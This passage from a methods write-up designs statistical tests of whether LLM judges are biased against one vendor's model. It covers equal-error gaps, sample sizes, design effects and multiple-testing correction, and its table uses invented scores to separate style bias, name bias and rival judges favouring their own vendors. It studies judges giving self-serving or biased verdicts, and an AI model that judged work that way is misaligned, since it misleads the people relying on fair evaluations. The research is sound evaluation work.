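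Questions with an answer key allow a second test that does not depend on experts. It adapts Roytburg and colleagues' method for measuring self-preference. The experimenter finds questions that V's model and another model both got wrong and a third model got right. The questions must be hard, or strong models will supply too few such cases. Each judge compares the correct answer with V's wrong answer, then with the other model's wrong answer.

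equal-error gap = P(judge chooses V's wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the other wrong answer)

If judges choose V's wrong answers 22% of the time and the others' 30% of the time, the gap is −8 percentage points. A paired t-test, which Roytburg and colleagues also used, checks whether the average per-question difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

A negative gap can arise without bias, because V's mistakes may be easier to spot if its model sets out its working clearly or admits doubt, both of which are merits. The experimenter should therefore run the same comparison on correct answers, pairing one from V and one from another model each with the same wrong answer. If judges also choose V's correct answers less often than others', they are probably penalising V's text. If they choose them at least as often, V's answers may just be easier to check.

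### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in V's share from 50% to 45%, an effect about as large as the family preferences in Awuni and colleagues' panel. The number of independent comparisons is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no bias, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size. The 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that is equally likely to go either way, and the 0.05 is the gap of 5 points. Halving the gap to 2.5 points would quadruple the required sample size to 3,136.

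Four judges who compare the same pair do not provide four independent verdicts. The design effect is the factor by which the number of judgments must grow to make up for this. For k judges whose verdicts have an average correlation of ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The experimenter therefore needs 784 × 2.5 = 1,960 judgments, or 490 pairs with four judgments each. The table shows the requirement for other panels with the same correlation.

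| Judges per pair | Design effect | Judgments | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 784 | 784 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,176 | 588 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3,528 | 441 |

Doubling the panel from four judges to eight saves only 49 pairs, and even an unlimited number of judges would need 392 pairs. Kohli's results suggest that assuming a correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors is slightly cautious. The average was 0.33 to 0.39 on three sets of language questions and 0.44 when judges compared pairs of responses. At 0.44, four judges would need about 455 pairs.

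Each judgment takes two calls to the judge, one for each order, so 490 pairs require 3,920 calls. Running all four rounds takes 15,680.

The figure of 490 pairs assumes that the experimenter already knows V deserves 50%. In practice, the experimenter has to estimate V's fair share from the experts' verdicts, which also contain random error. If one expert assesses each pair, and the expert's verdicts correlate at 0.3 with each judge's, comparing V's share from the judges with its share from the experts takes about 800 pairs. Adding a second expert, whose verdicts correlate at 0.5 with the first's, reduces this to about 610. The experts' time is likely to be the main expense.

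Reversed verdicts also increase the number of comparisons needed. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, only 44.6% of verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. If the judges' bias appears only in stable verdicts, and V wins 45% of those, the test needs about 1,760 independent comparisons instead of 784.

A single hypothesis fixed in advance needs no correction for multiple testing. But an experimenter who also tests every other vendor, or every task separately, will find some "biases" by chance. Awuni et al. and Kuai et al. both used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones count as findings.

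For example, four vendors might have p-values of 0.008, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.200, with limits of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The third value is below its limit, so the first three count as significant, even though the second is above its limit.

### Matching results to explanations

The table uses invented scores to show the percentage share of support that experts and judges would give V against its three rivals under different explanations. The "Experts" column is for the original answers, the other shares come from the judges, and the last column gives the equal-error gap in percentage points. Each row assumes a single cause and ignores random error.

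| Explanation | Experts | Blind | True names | Swapped names | Rewritten | Equal-error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V's answers are worse | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Judges dislike V's style | 50 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 50 | −8 |
| Judges react only to the names they see | 50 | 50 | 42 | 58 | 50 | 0 |
| Judges recognise V's style and apply its reputation | 50 | 42 | 42 | 58 | 50 | −8 |
| Rivals' judges favour their own vendors | 50 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
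| Experts and judges both dislike V's style | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 50 | −8 |

Task mismatch gives the same results as the first row until the experimenter splits them by task. V might then get 34% on long explanations and 50% on code, with the experts and judges agreeing on both.

In the blind round, a judge may mark V's text down because it is biased against the style, or because it recognises V from the style and is biased against V. Swapping the names can distinguish the two. If the bias is against the style, the judge still marks V's text down under a rival's name. If the judge uses the style only to identify the author, it may go by the false name and penalise the rival's text instead. Narrative bias in a blind comparison would therefore appear as a penalty that stays the same when true names are shown, because the judge has already identified V, but moves to the rival's text when the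 names are swapped. The pattern would be less clear if the judge detects the mismatch between name and style.

In the fifth row, each rival's judge lowers V's figure by 12 points when comparing V with the judge's own vendor, while V's judge favours no vendor. The loss disappears when the experimenter leaves out comparisons in which the judge and the rival share a vendor. In the last row, the experts' figure for V also rises to 50% when they read the rewritten answers. This rise distinguishes a shared dislike of V's style from a real difference in content.

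Real results will usually have several causes. Suppose the experts give V 46%, before and after rewriting, and the judges give it 39% in the blind round, 35% under true names, 43% under swapped names and 45% after rewriting. If β is 1, the experts' verdicts justify putting V 4 points below an even share, but the blind judges put it 11 points below, an extra penalty of 7. Rewriting removes 6 of those 7 points, so most of the extra penalty comes from style. The remaining point is well within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points either way for 490 pairs. Showing the true names lowers V's share by another 4 points.
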